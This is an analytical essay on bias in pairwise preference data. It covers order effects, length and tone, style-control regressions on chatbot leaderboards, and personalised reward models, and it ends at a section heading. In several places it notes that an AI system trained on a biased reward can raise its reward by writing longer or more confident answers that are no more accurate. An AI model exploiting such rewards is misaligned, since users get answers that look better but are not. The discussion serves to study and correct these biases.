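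Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, counted how often people chose the response in the same position when a pair was shown in both orders. They did so for first and last position, and the higher of the two rates was 20%. This may have nothing to do with position. Someone who tosses a coin will pick the first response both times in 25% of cases, and a rater with no position bias who picks their preferred response 72% of the time will do so in 20%. A difference between the two rates would be better evidence of position bias, because inconsistency alone produces "first both times" and "last both times" equally often.

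Layout and effort could explain why the programmers' figure is so much larger than the rest. The programmers were in the middle of their own work, the two suggestions were stacked, and choosing the bottom one took an extra keypress. They also didn't have to justify their choice, which is hard to do without looking at both suggestions. The annotators for both HelpSteer datasets had to write a reason, those in PARIKSHA recorded a spoken one, and those in PRIMEAPE spent an average of 12 minutes on each comparison.

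These conditions all differ at once, so we can't tell how much of the 86% is due to the stacking, the shortcut or the lack of a reason to read carefully. The figures from careful paid annotators may still be a poor guide to a personalised reward if the data come from a user who clicks one of two answers just to get on with something else.

### LLM judges are a separate matter

Much of the literature on position bias is about LLM judges, in which the effects are often far larger than in people and vary from model to model. Koo and colleagues showed models the same responses in both orders, and a small model called Baize picked the last response both times in 95% of cases. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports 27 sets of judgements in which LLMs chose the first text anywhere from 11% to 92% of the time. One model, judging the same kind of text twice in one day, chose the first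 text 11% of the time and then 49%.

Response order still affects somewhat newer LLM judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first response won on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and on 17 with GPT-4.1-mini. The twelve judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested also tended to favour the first response, though the effect varied with the criterion and the language. A developer therefore can't use an LLM judge to estimate which position a person favours, let alone how strongly.

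### Adding an order term

The extra term that statisticians use for home advantage in sport also works for position. In 1977, Davidson and Beaver proposed what amounts to adding a number δ, the order term, to the log-odds of whichever item comes first:

log-odds of A over B = (sA − sB) + δ, if A comes first

log-odds of A over B = (sA − sB) − δ, if A comes second

The rater favours the first response if δ is positive and the second if it is negative. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives the example of taste tests, in which people may prefer something simply because they tried it first.

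Suppose a rater picks A 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are about 2 and 0. Their average, 1, is the score gap, and half their difference, also 1, is the order term. If A had always come first, the analyst would know only that the score gap and the order term add up to 2. The rater's preference for A could then come entirely from the score gap, entirely from the order term, or from both.

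The same reasoning works when the pairs are all different. The fit chooses δ so that the model predicts as many wins for the first-placed responses as there were. If a coin flip decides the order, the first-placed responses are no better than the others on average, so any surplus of wins over 50% must come from their position. The fit can then estimate the scores by comparing responses, or features of the text, that have appeared in both positions. According to *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), an analyst can also set a prior on the order term without changing the assumptions about the scores, which is useful when there are few data.

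The model uses the same order effect for every pair. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) criticises this assumption in models of sport, because the advantage may differ between strong and weak competitors. With AI responses, the assumption may also fail because a rater who sometimes stops reading early behaves differently from one who always leans slightly towards the first response. For example, a rater might accept the first response without considering the second 30% of the time, and otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. When the two responses have equal scores, this rater picks the first one 65% of the time, which implies an order term of 0.6. When the scores differ by 3, they pick the better response 97% of the time if it comes first and 67% if it comes second, which implies an order term of 1.3. No single δ therefore fits both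 pairs, and even with an order term of 1.3, the estimated score gap in the second pair is 2 instead of 3.

### What random placement does

Most developers randomize the order of responses and leave the order term out of the model. Randomizing prevents order from systematically favoring any response, but order still affects the rater's choices. The table shows the effect when A's true score is 1 higher than B's and each comes first half the time.

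| Order advantage | A wins when first | A wins when second | Average | Gap that the average implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 76% | 70% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 1.8 | 94% | 31% | 63% | 0.52 |

An advantage of 0.13, the figure from HelpSteer2-Preference, makes almost no difference. With an advantage of 1, the fit underestimates the gap by a fifth, and with the programmers' advantage of 1.8, by nearly half. The estimated gap shrinks because each choice by a rater who is strongly influenced by position gives less information about the responses. A still gets the higher score, so random placement preserves the ranking better than it preserves the size of the gaps.

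Chi and colleagues randomised the order of suggestions in *Copilot Arena* to remove the top–bottom bias from their rankings, and fitted the scores without an order term. The best and worst of their ten AI models differed by only 0.22, so the best would beat the worst 55% of the time. Two different kinds of bias would each make the top suggestion win 86% of the time. If every user leaned towards it by 1.8 on the score scale, the true gap between the best and worst models would be roughly 0.46. If 72% of the votes went to it automatically and the other 28% came from fair comparisons, the true gap would be nearer 0.8. An order term would fully correct the estimated gap in the first case but only partly in the second.

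When the order of responses is randomised, the exact form of the order term may matter less than including one. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) scored texts on several qualities using comparisons by an LLM judge. The scores hardly changed when they gave each quality its own order term instead of using one for all the qualities. Although an LLM made these choices, the statistical reason for the result would apply to people's choices too.

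Random placement also leaves uneven splits in small samples. With 20 comparisons, about one person in nine will see the better response in the same position at least 14 times. If the true gap and the order advantage are both 1, the apparent gap would average 1.19 for someone who saw the better response first 14 times and 0.47 for someone who saw it first six times. Ordinary sampling error, about 0.5 for 20 comparisons, is larger than the effect of these uneven splits, but they add to it.

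Twenty choices from one person aren't enough to estimate an order term well either. Suppose all twenty were between A and B, and A came first in ten. A rater with the same gap and order advantage would have a 28% chance of picking A all ten times it came first. If that happened, the fitted order term would be infinite unless the analyst added a penalty or also used other people's choices.

Any such correction depends on knowing where each response appeared. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined three sets of human preferences and randomly decided which response in each pair to call A. They assigned these labels after people had chosen, so the choices would split about evenly between A and B even if the original placement had affected them. Shuffling at that stage can prevent a model from learning to favour one label,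 but it can't undo the effect of the original placement. Without a record of that placement, nobody can estimate the order term.

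## Effects of length, formatting and tone

A developer can detect a rater's habit of picking the response on the left by swapping the two responses on the screen. Swapping doesn't affect the choices of a rater who keeps picking the longer response, because each response keeps its own length, headings and tone. That rater may not have a bad habit at all and may just like long answers.

### A taste, a changing weight or a shortcut

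Suppose a user compares two equally accurate answers, one of 400 words and one of 200, and picks the longer one 73% of the time. If the user likes long answers, this fits the Bradley–Terry model, because length can add to the score just as accuracy or warmth can. If every 100 words add 0.5 to the score, the 400-word answer scores 1 point higher than the 200-word one. It scores 1.5 points higher than a 100-word answer, so the user should pick it over that one 82% of the time.

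The Bradley–Terry model can fit a person whose preference for length is nonlinear, such as someone who thinks 300 words is ideal and scores answers lower the further they are from that length. It can also fit a user who wants long answers about history and short ones about arithmetic, since both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. If a developer gives length the same weight for all prompts, the model will mispredict this user's choices, but the error comes from a poor choice of features rather than from the Bradley–Terry formula.

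The Bradley–Terry formula fails when the effect of length or formatting depends on which answers are compared or how they are displayed. Suppose a user notices length only when one answer is at least twice as long as the other. Length then has no effect between answers of 200 and 300 words, or between 300 and 450, but it shifts the log-odds by, say, 1 between 200 and 450. No scores can reproduce this, because two score gaps of zero can't add up to a gap of 1. The formula also fails if the user likes headings on a laptop but ignores them on a phone, although a developer who records the device can give headings a separate weight on each.

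A user who doesn't care about length may still choose the longer response because they can't tell which one is more accurate and guess that the longer one is. These choices fit the Bradley–Terry model as well as a real preference for length does, so a developer who sees only the choices can't tell the two apart. But the fitted reward is misleading, because an AI system trained on it can get a higher reward by adding words without being more accurate. De Langis and colleagues found that people often leave much of a response unread, so raters have many opportunities to guess this way.

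### How style control works

The usual remedy is to measure style and add it to the model as a nuisance term, meaning a term that absorbs an influence the developer doesn't want in the score. The best-known version comes from Chatbot Arena, whose operators at the time introduced it in August 2024 in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* It works like this:

1. For each vote, record which AI model wrote the response on the left and which wrote the one on the right. A logistic regression of the votes on these records gives every AI model its Bradley–Terry score.
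2. Measure the style of both responses. LMSYS counted tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), headers, lists and pieces of bold text.
3. For each feature, subtract one response's count from the other's and divide by the sum of the two. Then rescale the results so that the features are comparable.
4. Add these differences to the regression, each with its own coefficient γ, and fit everything together.

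The fitted model is then

log-odds of A over B = (sA − sB) + γ₁ × (length difference) + γ₂ × (header difference) + …

The scores now estimate how the AI models would compare if their responses had the same style. Dividing the difference in length between two responses by their combined length makes it proportional. A difference of 20 tokens gives 0.02 when the responses have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20.

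LMSYS fitted the regression with different sets of features and reported these coefficients:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

Length matters far more than the other three features. Adding it to the regression lowers the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031, so most of the apparent preference for lists is associated with the length of the responses that contain them. If the rescaled unit is one standard deviation, as is common, a response one unit longer than an equally good rival wins 56% of the time. This effect is modest, but AI models on a leaderboard are often close together. If a model's responses are one unit longer than another's and win 57% of the time, controlling for length lowers its win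 rate to 51%. When the regression included all four features, Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

LMSYS's regression divides the difference in length between two responses by their combined length, so the resulting differences are not additive. For responses of 100, 200 and 400 tokens, the difference is 0.33 for each neighbouring pair, which adds up to 0.67, but only 0.60 between the shortest and the longest. Giving each response a fixed score for its length can't produce these differences, so the regression assumes a slight version of the changing weight that the Bradley–Terry model forbids. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, used a curve that flattens much more sharply. By their formula, two gaps of one standard deviation count for 0.76 each, while a single gap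 twice as large counts for 0.96 instead of 1.52. They argue that extra length should matter less as the gap grows. That seems reasonable, but no one appears to have checked which curve describes an individual rater.

In 2025, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) added emoji count and response tone to its regression. A language model sorted each chatbot's side of the conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. After Arena controlled for tone and style, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

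Neutral responses lost to every tone except negative, and very negative responses beat negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suspects that this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where a chatbot that holds back disappoints the user. A user who enjoys insults only when they ask for them has consistent preferences, but a regression with one coefficient per tone averages the effect of tone over all prompts.

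Arena has since extended the method beyond style features such as length and bold text. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in March 2026 the site began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Voters favored the response on the left, and also favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. In May 2026 Arena added an order term for the first effect and a separate term for the second to the Bradley–Terry fit. It did not report the size of either effect.

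### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, reports how votes change with length in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Users of its chat software choose an AI model to talk to, and the software occasionally shows them a second response from a different model. They can pick either response, or answer "both good" or "both bad". A response 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

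The two percentages don't add up to 100 because of ties. Assuming left or right position has no effect, about 13% of these comparisons were ties, and the longer response won 77% of the rest. That is a log-odds advantage of 1.2, much larger than Arena's 0.25, but 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words. Spread evenly over that length, the advantage would be only 0.06 per 100 tokens.

Scale counts a tie as half a win for each side. The loss for a tie is half the penalty for predicting a win plus half the penalty for predicting a defeat, which pulls the two scores together. If the longer response has 67 wins, 13 ties and 20 defeats, the fit treats it as winning 73.5% of the time, which gives a score gap of 1.02, compared with 1.21 without the ties. Arena discards skipped votes in its new comparisons, so the same choices would give a larger gap there. "Both good" and "both bad" also count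 the same, although a user who keeps answering "both bad" is telling the developer something different.

Before adding any style features, Scale includes in its regression a constant bonus for the left-hand response, which works like an order term, and a bonus for the model the user was already talking to. That model might win because its response follows smoothly from its earlier ones, which has little to do with quality. But the user also chose to talk to it, perhaps because they like how it writes. On a leaderboard, the second bonus keeps popular models from gaining an advantage from their popularity, but in a personalised reward it could absorb part of the preference that the developer is trying to learn.

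Scale then adds the differences in tokens, formatting elements and loading time. Users tended to prefer responses that were longer, had more formatting and took longer to load. Scale suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought. The slower responses may also have been better, since some came from versions of Claude that reason at length before answering, and these beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. When Scale controlled for loading time alone, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh. If thinking improved its answers, some of that fall could be a penalty for thinking.

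### Why the coefficients are only correlations

These leaderboards didn't assign length or tone at random, so a style coefficient also includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany the style. Suppose a user doesn't care about length but likes answers that show their working, and each step of working adds 0.25 to the score and 50 words to the answer. A regression that includes word count but not the number of steps will attribute an increase of 0.5 to every 100 words. Subtracting this as length bias would remove the credit the user gave for the working. LMSYS gives a similar example, in which an explanation of the reasoning makes an answer both longer and better. Scale and Arena both warn about hidden influences of this kind.

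The mistake can also reward bad answers. Dubois and colleagues point out that someone could cheat a length-controlled leaderboard by truncating every answer their model does badly on. Short answers would then lose badly, the regression would attribute the losses to length, and the correction would restore the lost points. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues add a mild penalty on the length coefficient so that the regression attributes differences to the AI model first and to length only afterwards.

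The effect of length is even harder to separate out when a reward function scores individual responses. On a leaderboard, each AI model writes many responses of different lengths, so the regression can compare its longer and shorter ones. A reward function takes the text of each response as input and can learn to count words. If the length term is a simple difference in word counts, the developer can move any part of it into the reward without changing any prediction. People's choices therefore don't determine how much of the length effect belongs in the reward, and the developer has to decide. An order term doesn't have this problem, because the same response can appear on either side and its text doesn't show which.

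Pooled coefficients also don't show how much people differ. An average length coefficient of about 0.25 could mean that everyone slightly prefers longer responses, or that half the voters ignore length and the other half have a coefficient of about 0.5. None of these leaderboards reports separate coefficients for individuals. They would be hard to estimate from Scale's data, since about 60% of its users took part in three comparisons or fewer.

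### Experiments that change the style

In an experiment, the researcher decides how long, polished or confident each response is. In an early example, *Style Over Substance* (2023) by Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji, crowd workers, experts and language models compared answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. The judges may have missed the factual errors, or noticed them but given them less weight. The result also depends on how severe each flaw was, and there is no common scale for comparing flaws as different as a wrong date and a missing paragraph.

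Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, come closer to isolating a shortcut. They used hidden instructions to make five AI models write in different styles. One instruction asked for a cautious, uncertain tone, another for an authoritative and persuasive one, and two more asked for simple or complex language. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions. One group of crowd workers scored the responses from 1 to 5 for quality, and another group marked errors. Hosking and colleagues then checked 300 of the 1,500 responses themselves as a stand-in for experts. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of responses that each group marked as factually wrong:

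| Hidden instruction on tone | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the responses where the experts found the most. They reported errors a little over half as often as the experts did in cautious responses, and less than a tenth as often in authoritative ones. They were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence per pair, and the study's median pay was about £13 an hour, which works out to under three minutes to check two responses for seven kinds of error.

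The experts' percentages are rough because they rest on only 50 to 60 responses per tone, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The experts were also the researchers themselves, who had a hypothesis about the result. The crowd workers' figures are firmer because they cover several times as many responses. The crowd workers reported about three times as many errors in the cautious responses as in the authoritative ones, even though the two may have contained equally many. This is hard to explain as a preference for an authoritative tone, because the workers were judging whether the response was factually wrong, not whether they liked it.

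It is less certain that missing errors changes which response people prefer. Responses that raters found more assertive also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but good responses may just sound more assertive. Workers saw two responses at a time but rated each from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between them. Hosking and colleagues averaged several workers' scores and didn't report whether some people were more easily swayed than others.

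In the same paper, the researchers sometimes paired a response with one written for a different prompt. Workers correctly marked the misplaced response as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though changing the prompt doesn't change whether a factual claim is true. Their bad first impression seems to have influenced their ratings of qualities they were supposed to judge separately.

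The other result suggests that a rater's weights depend partly on what the developer has just asked them to think about. Workers who had to look for particular errors before scoring quality gave scores that followed those errors more closely than the scores of workers who gave only an overall rating. The study compared two groups of workers, so it doesn't show that one person's weights changed. But a reward fitted to someone's answers on one form might not describe the same person using another.

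In these data, people gave higher scores to longer responses until the responses became repetitive, and lower scores after that. A Bradley–Terry model can fit this pattern with a fixed score for each response, but not with a single coefficient for length. A developer who uses a single coefficient could conclude that a user has no preference about length when the user strongly prefers medium-length responses.

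### Developers and LLM judges on code

People don't prefer longer responses in every setting. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, compared programmers' choices with those of 13 LLM judges. They took about 500 logged choices from each of three settings: suggestions in a code editor, answers to coding questions in a chat, and edits the programmer had requested. For each setting, a language model and three engineers drew up a list of ten qualities, such as conciseness, clarity and error handling. Another language model marked which response in each pair did better on each quality. Mittal and colleagues then fitted one logistic regression to the programmers' choices and one to each judge's, and compared the weights.

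In the chat setting, four judges gave clear, detailed explanations significantly more weight than programmers did, by about 0.3 in log-odds. Three judges gave less weight than programmers did to detail specific to the programmer's problem, by 0.6 to 0.7. Mittal and colleagues conclude that judges prefer longer explanations of code and programmers prefer shorter ones, but the gap in weights by itself shows only that programmers value explanation less than the four judges do. In the code editor, programmers cared more than five of the judges did about explicit, readable code.

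A developer who used these judges in place of programmers would therefore build the wrong style into the reward. Length also biases LLM judges in other settings. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the results with its ordinary answers. The judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, preferred the concise answers to the ordinary ones 22.9% of the time and the detailed answers 64.3% of the time. Controlling for length narrowed the gap, with rates of 41.9% and 51.6%. *Style Outweighs Substance* also reports that LLM judges put style above factual accuracy and safety.

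Mittal and colleagues observed choices without rewriting any code, so hidden influences are as much of a problem here as on the leaderboards. They kept only the cases where the programmer accepted the second suggestion, because people often accept the top one in a code editor without looking at the other. The remaining choices are more likely to reflect real comparison, but they may come from unusually careful users or from pairs in which the second suggestion was plainly better.

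The weights describe programmers in general, with no separate results for individuals. However, disagreements between annotators and the original users hint that individual differences matter. On 30 examples from each setting, the annotators' majority choice matched the original user's 83% of the time in the code editor, 70% in chat and 67% on edits. Some of the disagreement must be inconsistency, since people don't always agree with themselves. Some probably reflects preferences that a personalised reward is meant to capture, such as whether a programmer likes comments in their code.

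### Is style noise or part of what people want?

People who run leaderboards have a good reason to subtract the effects of style, because they want to know which AI model is more capable, and a developer can make any model wordier with one line of instructions. Dubois and colleagues put this in causal terms. The AI model determines the response's length, which influences the judge, and they want to measure only the part of the model's effect on the judge that doesn't pass through length. Hosking and colleagues add that a pleasing response isn't always useful.

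Others see less need to correct for these effects. AlpacaEval, the benchmark that Dubois and colleagues revised, originally had no length correction because its designers had found that people, like the LLM judge, preferred longer responses. They added one after AI developers began to exploit this preference. LMSYS describes style as part of how people judge a response and publishes rankings with and without a correction for it. It also concedes that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. Headings help readers find what they need, and a friendly tone may be most of what someone wants from a conversation.

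The case for removing all style effects from a personalised reward is weak, because such a reward is meant to capture preferences like wanting bullet points and no emoji. Setting the length difference to zero also assumes that the user doesn't care whether an answer takes one minute or ten to read.

The objection to keeping style is strongest when the user treats it as a sign of something else, such as accuracy. Picking the longer answer is still sensible if longer answers are more accurate in the comparisons the user sees. But once a developer trains an AI system on the resulting reward, the system can produce longer answers that are no more accurate. A user who trusts a confident tone is more likely to be misled, because an AI system can easily sound confident when it is wrong, and confident answers may have contained more errors in Hosking and colleagues' data.

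A developer would need two tests to tell whether a user likes a certain length or tone for its own sake or uses it as a shortcut for judging quality. In the first, the user would choose between responses that have the same content and differ only in length or tone. If the user still prefers the longer version, extra facts can't be the reason, but the user might be assuming that it contains more. The developer would then repeat the test with the facts already checked and the errors marked. If the preference disappears, the user was probably relying on a shortcut; otherwise, it is probably a matter of taste.

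Testing one user for a length preference is feasible only if the preference is strong. If a user prefers the longer version as strongly as Scale's users preferred responses that were 2,000 tokens longer, about 25 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Showing that it disappears once the facts are checked would take about 100 comparisons, half of them with the errors marked. If the preference were only as strong as Arena's coefficient of 0.25, detecting it would take about 500 comparisons.

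Asking users about their choices takes much less work. It may be enough to identify a taste for a style, since most people know whether they like emoji. It is less useful for identifying a mental shortcut, because someone who reads a confident tone as a sign of accuracy may sincerely answer that they chose the more accurate response.

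## What the departures do to a reward fitted to one person

A personalised reward can go wrong in three ways. It can be imprecise because the rater has made few choices. It can rank responses correctly but understate how strongly the rater prefers one to another. Or it can favour responses that the rater would reject after a closer look. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind fixes only the imprecision.

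### Variance, shrinkage and a wrong direction

Scores fitted to one rater's choices are imprecise even when the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but the standard error halves each time the number of comparisons quadruples.

Careless choices shrink the fitted reward gaps between responses. Suppose a rater clicks at random in 30% of comparisons and follows the model in the rest. With a true gap of 2, they pick the better response 88% of the time when attentive but 77% overall, which gives a fitted gap of 1.19. A true gap of 1 becomes 0.67. With more data, the estimates converge on these smaller gaps, although the order of the responses stays correct.

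Shrinkage can change the order of answers by reward if it affects some qualities more than others. Suppose a user who notices an error counts it as a loss of 1.5, and counts 100 extra words as a loss of 1. The user would rather have a correct answer than a flawed one that is 100 words shorter. But they notice the error only half the time, so when two answers differ only in the error, they pick the correct one 66% of the time. The fitted penalty for the error is therefore 0.66, while the penalty for length is still 1 because the user can always see which answer is longer. As a result, the fitted reward is higher for the shorter, flawed answer.

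A reward can also go wrong because it leaves out something that influences the choice. Let x be the difference between two responses in a quality the developer measures, and z the difference in an influence the developer leaves out. If the log-odds of the rater's choice are w·x + b·z, and the effects are small, the fitted weight on x is roughly

w + b × (covariance of x and z) / (variance of x)

When responses are placed at random, position is uncorrelated with quality on average, so the error it causes shrinks as comparisons accumulate. But if longer answers tend to contain more examples, and the developer measures only examples, the weight on examples will include some of the effect of length no matter how many comparisons the rater makes.

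| Departure | Main effect on one person's reward | Do more comparisons of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| None (choices vary as the model predicts) | Imprecise scores | Yes |
| Careless choices | Gaps too small | No |
| Order habit with random placement | Gaps too small, and in small samples a tilt towards responses that happened to be on the favoured side | Only with the tilt |
| Length or tone as a shortcut | Wrong direction | No |
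| Near-copies mixed with unlike pairs | Too much weight on details visible only in near-copies | No |
| Cycle | Depends on which pairs the rater saw | Only by revealing the cycle |

The effect of a cycle on the fitted reward depends on which pairs the rater sees, because the model infers the missing comparisons from the others. Suppose a rater would pick A over B, B over C and C over A 73% of the time each, but never sees A with C. The fitted scores are 2, 1 and 0, so the model predicts that the rater will pick A over C 88% of the time, when the true figure is 27%. If the rater had never seen A with B instead, B would have had the highest score.

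Pooling data from many raters hides some of these errors. Suppose A is more accurate than B, which is worth 1 to every rater, but B is longer. Half the raters like length, which adds 1.5 to B, and the other half dislike it, which subtracts 1.5. The first group picks A 38% of the time and the second 92%, so together they pick A 65% of the time. A reward fitted to the pooled choices therefore puts A ahead by 0.62, and the two opposite biases show up only as a gap smaller than 1. A reward fitted to one rater from the first group puts B ahead by 0.5. Pooling removes only the part of a bias that differs between people, so if most raters like length, the pooled reward will favor it too.

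### 115 users with up to 20 scores each

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked 20 AI models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users. They chose these users from the 13,383 in a public dataset because each had voted at least 25 times; the chosen users averaged 59 queries each. They compared each user's ranking with the overall ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. When the rankings were based on Bradley–Terry scores, the correlation averaged 0.04 and was below 0.1 for 57% of users.

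Repeating the analysis on the same votes with Elo ratings gave an average correlation of 0.43. Elo ratings start equal, then rise after each win and fall after each loss, by more when the result is surprising.

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that people's preferences differ so much that an overall leaderboard is misleading for most of them. They attribute the higher Elo figure to Elo smoothing individual rankings towards the aggregate, but each user's Elo ratings depended only on that user's own votes. Smoothing can pull a user's ratings closer to one another, but not towards other people's ranking. The agreement with the aggregate must already have been in the users' votes, and the Bradley–Terry fits somehow failed to capture it.

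The other possible reading is that nobody can reliably estimate 20 scores from so few choices. A user who casts 59 votes sees each model about six times and at most 59 of the 190 possible pairs. Suppose all 115 users had the same preferences, and the better model in a typical pair won about 70% of the time. By a rough calculation, sampling error alone would limit the correlation with the true ranking to about 0.6 for a user with 59 votes and 0.4 for one with 25. The Elo average of 0.43 is therefore not far from what complete agreement would produce.

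The spread between users is also weak evidence that they differ. Their Bradley–Terry correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Random orderings give correlations with a standard deviation of 0.23 for 20 models and 0.28 for 14. Each user's correlation covered only the models they had tried, so the spread looks much like chance.

Yet sampling error doesn't fully explain the 0.04 either, since it should have hurt the Elo rankings about as much. The fitting may also contribute. For a user with 25 votes, each model appears in only two or three comparisons, so an average model has a one-in-four to one-in-two chance of winning them all or losing them all. Without a penalty on large scores, such a model's Bradley–Terry score is infinite, and the order among several such models can depend on when the software stops iterating.

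The paper's reliability checks don't establish whether users really disagree. Gârbacea and colleagues resampled the 115 users 10,000 times and got a 95% interval of −0.01 to 0.10 for the Bradley–Terry average. The average is therefore precise, but 115 very noisy rankings could produce the same average even if all the users agreed. The paper doesn't report two tests that would have been more informative. One is to split each user's votes in half and check whether the two resulting rankings agree. The other is to simulate votes on the same pairs from users who all share the overall scores, then refit the model.

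Gârbacea and colleagues also used a network to predict users' ratings from the topics and style of their queries. Its error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley–Terry than the error from predicting the average user's ratings. This is weak evidence of real differences between users, because they tested the network on only 18 users and had chosen its design by its performance on the same 18. People probably do differ in which AI models they prefer, but we can learn almost nothing about how much from a correlation of 0.04.

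### Shared components and personal weights

Because one person's choices can't support many free scores, developers learn most of the reward from other people and leave only a few numbers to fit for each user. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, present a method called PReF, in which person i's reward for a response is a weighted sum of shared components:

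reward = λi1 × φ1 + λi2 × φ2 + … + λiJ × φJ

The components φ are the same for everyone, and the weights λ belong to the person. The method works in three steps:

1. Many people judge the same pairs of responses, and a neural network learns a handful of components that account for how their choices differ.
2. A new user compares 10 to 20 pairs. The developer keeps the components fixed and estimates only the user's weights, by logistic regression with a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero.
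3. After each choice, the system shows the pair about which the current weights are most uncertain. In the paper's tests, 15 pairs chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

To test PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues asked 28 volunteers to compare 30 pairs of responses each. They fitted each volunteer's weights to the first 15 choices. In the last 15, volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%). This shows that the method produced responses people liked, but not that it had learned how each person's preferences differed from the others'. If most volunteers wanted more detail than GPT-4o usually gives, for example, using the same weights for everyone could have produced a similar result. Comparing each personalised response with one personalised for a different volunteer would have tested whether the method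 had learned individual differences.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, make that kind of comparison for predicting choices. They started from LoRe, a 2025 method similar to PReF in which each person's weights must be positive and add up to one. Under that rule, two people can't give the same component opposite signs. Eldagla and colleagues dropped the rule and split the weights in two:

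person's weights = population weights + personal deviation

Setting each person's deviation from the population weights to zero leaves a single reward for everyone, so the resulting loss in accuracy measures what personalisation adds. One test used 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between AI responses, with a median of 225 pairs each. The full model beat an off-the-shelf reward model by 3 percentage points, but removing the deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Restricting the test to the people with the most data did not reveal a benefit. For 60 people who were not in the training data, fitting a deviation to five of each person's choices made predictions 1.2 percentage points less accurate than using the population weights alone. Personalisation gave no reliable benefit on the PRISM data either, which has far fewer pairs per person.

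The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. Eldagla and colleagues built artificial users with known and often opposite tastes. A reward fitted to each user predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared reward predicted 52%. When they planted opposite preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But the planted preferences were clear and consistent, and real ones may be weaker or depend on features that the model doesn't represent. Eldagla and colleagues therefore describe their result as a limit on what the method can recover, and don't conclude that individual preferences are absent.

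Results on simulated users also vary by method. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* includes a comparison on simulated users with very diverse tastes. A single shared Bradley–Terry reward scored 90.4%, ahead of LoRe at 89.0% and PReF at 87.7%. PReF scored 94.4% for users in its training data but only 81.1% for new ones. The paper's own method, which tracks how uncertain each user's weights are, scored 95.3%.

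### How a habit gets into the weights

Fitting a small set of weights reduces variance, but any bias in those weights affects every response the system scores. GPT-4 labelled one of the components that PReF learned "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". Suppose a user has no preference between concise and elaborate answers but favours the one on the left, with an order advantage of 1. If the elaborate answer is on the left in 14 of 20 comparisons, the user will pick it 59% of the time on average, and before any penalty the fitted gap is 0.37 in favour of elaborate answers. The user then gets wordier replies to every question because the elaborate answers were on the left more often.

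Choosing the most informative pairs doesn't remove this kind of error. If PReF's estimate of how much a user likes elaboration is uncertain, it generates a pair that differs sharply in elaboration. A user who treats length as a sign of accuracy will pick the longer response again, and the wrong estimate will become more certain.

A software bug provides an extreme example of a reward learning a surface cue. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's published code stored the chosen response as ordinary text but the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. The components all learned this difference, and accuracy on new pairs was about 98%, falling to about 59% once the formatting was corrected. Testing on new pairs had not exposed the problem because those pairs contained the same brackets. Similarly, if a user habitually picks the longer response in both the training and the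 test comparisons, a reward that has learned to count words will look accurate.

Some benchmarks avoid the effects of people's choosing habits by not using their choices. In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote one response that met a user's known needs and one that ignored them. Reward models trained for personalisation identified the right response 49% to 68% of the time. Each user contributed only one query and compared no responses, so the benchmark can't measure how well a method handles the way a real person chooses.

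### Wrong labels and an accuracy score that hides them

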